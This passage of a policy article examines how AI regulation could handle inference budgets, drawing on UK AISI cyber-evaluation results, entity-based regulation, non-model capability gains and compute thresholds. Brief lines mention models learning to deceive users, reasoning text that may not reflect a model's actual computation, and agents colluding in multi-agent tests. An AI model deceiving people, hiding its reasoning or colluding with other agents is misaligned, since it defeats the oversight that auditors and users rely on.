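
### Test results depend on the budget

Capability is the most direct trigger, since regulators worry about dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act already defines its strictest class by capability, although models usually enter it through the compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, has urged Congress to commission a definition of frontier models based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. But someone has to measure those capabilities, and the result depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use.

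The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, has measured this effect. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. An attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

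AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If a law set its threshold at 20 per cent, a developer that tested with 2 million tokens could honestly report that the model was below it.

Test results also depend on how testers divide the token budget. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of solving each task with 2 million tokens, 25 separate attempts would use 50 million tokens and succeed at least once 72 per cent of the time, more than twice the success rate of the single long attempt. But if the model always solved one task in twenty and never solved the others, more short attempts would add nothing. A regulator therefore needs the results for each task as well as the average.

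AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task it can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens, AISI put the horizon at 16 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates that the best current models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the growth trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger token budget. If the horizon doubled every four months with the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months with the larger one.

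AISI calculated the low-budget horizons from the successes models had reached within their first 2.5 million tokens. Greenblatt's objection to METR's cost curves also applies here, because an agent that knew its budget was small might work differently and do better. The gap between 2 and 14 hours may therefore be too large. This matters little for a capability trigger, which should depend on the high-budget result.

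### Where larger budgets help

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five public tests covering several fields. The models could submit up to 999 answers in each run, with compaction for long histories.

| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
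|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Tokens still matter in software, where the gains were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's July article reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, even though it was tiny. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

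The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The scoring also favours large budgets, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model received no feedback and could not tell which submission was correct. An attacker who can test each answer would benefit from having one correct answer among many, but someone who has to pick one pathogen design from many might not.

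All ten models compared on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the tests did not reach any model's limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. A regulator could require developers to keep raising the budget until raising it further no longer helps, but this might be expensive. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

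An attempt with a billion tokens would cost $1,200 at the top of AISI's cost range, which is $60 for 50 million tokens. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $1.2 million. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might not be able to, which is why Transformer argued for a filter before the tests.

### What could an attacker with a given budget achieve?

If a model's ability keeps rising with the budget, testers may never find its absolute limit. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly ask the more practical question of what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time.

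For example, a criminal with $1,000 could pay for 100 attempts at $10 each. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the criminal could check the results, the criminal would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding. An intelligence agency with $1 million could make 100,000 attempts and would almost certainly succeed. The same model could therefore be below a danger threshold for the criminal and above it for the agency. Legislators would have to choose which attackers the test should represent.

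Small chances of success are hard to measure. If a model fails all of 100 test attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, the criminal would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To rule this out, testers would need far more attempts than the criminal could make, or a reliable way to predict rare successes from partial progress.

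The answer also goes out of date, because as costs fall, more people can afford the same attack each year. Goemans and colleagues propose retesting released models when users discover better techniques, and forecasting how much more capable the models could become. They think forecasting is most promising for inference because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for it. They concede that a developer may be unable to anticipate everything users will get a model to do.

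### Regulating companies instead of models

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. If finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a company may prefer to run fewer tests or use smaller budgets for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this would be especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about advanced models. Researchers also still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise for a law to apply only once these questions are settled, because one of the main purposes of regulation is to answer them.

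Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate each large AI company as a whole. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an example, and they suggest that a law could count compute spending alone. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the company manages them badly. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine changes much less after it leaves the factory.

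A trigger based on company spending would cover small models from large companies. o1-mini would almost certainly have been below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but OpenAI's spending would have brought the model under oversight. Regulators could also address dangers that come from the company rather than any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety software or a foreign government stealing a training method. They could examine dozens of small models that work together, even if none would cross a threshold alone.

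Regulators also would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any of its models or systems. It could report separately before any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whether through training, longer reasoning or better software.

The sample law counts spending on any activity intended to develop general-purpose models, so it would presumably count inference that generates training data or runs AI agents doing research on future models, but not inference for customers. The law would not cover anyone who only ran existing models, however much inference they used.

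Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. The group of leading companies has been fairly stable, but their budgets have not. A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it spent less than half that on compute, and could soon cover many companies well behind the leaders.

One objection is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

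They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. They argue that even then, special oversight would still be needed for the largest companies, whose systems would be the most advanced, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and say that strict limits on using or possessing powerful models might become necessary but would seriously threaten personal liberty. Inference scaling strengthens this objection because someone with a modest open-weight model can pay for more compute to improve its performance on a few tasks.

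Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered rules based on how AI is used, and thought these would probably burden far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. They thought a business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees it. Rules on use also come too late for some dangers, since a model may learn during training to deceive people, and its users may be unable to tell.

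A law can combine these triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the whole company once it has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test for its stricter duties. Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. According to a 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US executive branch is considering one for AI that would bind all frontier developers. This would still require a definition of "frontier developer".

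### Gains that come from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues explain why oversight of the model alone may not be enough. They define "non-model gains" as improvements in capability that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. They divide today's gains into three kinds:

- Inference gains come from using more compute on each task.
- Systems gains come from tools, specialised fine-tuning and software that coordinates several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
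- Asset gains come from things that developers and testers lack, such as secret weapons research or data on unpublished pathogens.

An attacker can combine these gains, for example by building software that searches for security flaws and running it for millions of tokens. Inference gains narrow the lead of closed models over open ones. They also make it harder for developers to predict what someone could do with a closed model after bypassing its safeguards.

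The boundary between model gains and inference gains is less clear than the definition suggests. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning made long reasoning useful, so part of any inference gain comes from training. Regulators therefore cannot calculate the inference gain for one model and apply it to others.

Goemans and colleagues propose keeping oversight of models and adding four other kinds.

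**System governance** applies to companies that build products around other developers' models. If a company's coding agent is much more capable than the model inside it, that company should test the agent and limit its risks. Most products, such as language-learning apps, add too little capability to need this. The main difficulty is finding the few companies whose products do need it among so many.

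**Entity governance** covers an organisation's procedures, incentives and safety staff. For example, a company could require an extra review before offering a model with longer reasoning. Goemans and colleagues warn that this approach does little about open-weight models, may favour established companies and can become a paperwork exercise.

Agent governance deals with what people allow AI agents to do and how agents interact. Developers could restrict agents' access to computers, give each agent an identifier and set rules for communication between them. Testing many agents together could reveal collusion or conflicts that do not appear in tests of a single model.

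**Cloud governance** uses the records of companies that rent out chips or run models. Goemans and colleagues think it works best when several signals coincide, such as when a customer with no known legitimate purpose suddenly uses more inference and triggers an automatic warning about dangerous content. But they doubt that the inference needed for misuse will remain unusual enough to stand out.

Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that the base model still limits what inference and software can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so one could argue that regulators should keep focusing on those models. They reply that the abilities available to ordinary users are growing, so more people can do harm even if the best model still sets the upper limit. They want to supplement model oversight rather than replace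 it.

AISI's results support part of the objection. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before its limit of 100 million tokens, so more inference could not make up for the abilities it lacked. The newer Claude Mythos Preview completed most of the attack's stages on average. On most of the other tests, newer models also solved more tasks, and did so more reliably.

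The reply is strongest for an ability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level. Once an open model can attack a poorly defended hospital, a better model makes the hospital safer only if the hospital uses it for defence. Goemans and colleagues therefore also recommend measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

### Three reforms for inference budgets

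Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes narrower changes that would make inference part of existing rules:

1. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can choose for each call to a model. Signed technical specifications and logs would let auditors check the declaration.
2. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, including the largest one they offer.
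3. Developers would keep the full reasoning text in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request. They would also disclose any training methods that make this text a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

Declaring the limit would take little effort, and testing at the largest available budget would correct an obvious error in tests that use only short answers. But the limit applies to a single call, and Caparelli Piochi himself notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. Under a declared limit of 100,000 tokens, a customer could still use 50 million by making 500 calls, so testers would also need a budget for the whole task.

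Caparelli Piochi says none of the reforms requires a research breakthrough. Keeping the reasoning text does not require one, but he acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to ensure that the text reflects the model's actual computation. An auditor might read a complete and convincing record of that text and still not learn the real reason for an action. The reforms also depend on a company controlling the service. For open-weight models, he asks only for disclosure in the model's documentation, and he leaves distillation to separate rules.

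He suggests adding the reforms to the EU's Code of Practice. His main example of a gap in the rules is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold. But new testing duties in the Code's safety chapter would not normally apply to R1, because it is outside the strictest class. The declaration could instead be added to the documentation that the Act also requires for smaller general-purpose models, and regulators could use it to decide which of those models to test.

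### Training compute as a first filter

Under the alternatives, a regulator still has to decide which models to look at first. A developer can calculate training compute while planning a run, before there is a model to test. Caputo notes that scaling laws also let regulators roughly predict how large an advance a run will bring, which gives governments time to prepare. A company also knows its planned spending in advance, but a regulator can't tell from that figure which model deserves attention.

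Calculating training compute also costs almost nothing compared with running thousands of long tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is becoming harder to define. They ask whether a developer should count work twice when it restarts a failed run, and whether all use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. These questions matter most for models close to a threshold. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 50 times the European threshold, so changing what counts is unlikely to bring it below that level.

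Training compute also remains related to the best results a model can achieve. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an estimate that a model without reasoning training would need ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on three maths and science tests. A threshold based on older models is therefore about ten times too high for reasoning models on such tests. The error should be smaller when regulators compare reasoning models with one another, because all of them have this advantage.

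This is why many researchers who see the weaknesses of compute thresholds still want to keep them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, like Heim and Koessler, considers thresholds useful as a first filter, and calls them one of the best options currently available. Ord says they became important for lack of a viable alternative. Ansari, writing in September 2026, says researchers increasingly think that thresholds are useful for initial screening but that separate rules on inference are also needed.

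A filter based on training compute will still miss some capable small models, but a public institute could test those itself. AISI's suite has 71 short hacking tasks. Five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 per model at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, or $21,300 at $60, not counting staff. An institute could afford to test every prominent open-weight model this way and repeat the tests when better software appeared. Tests for biological weapons would be harder to automate and to repeat so cheaply.
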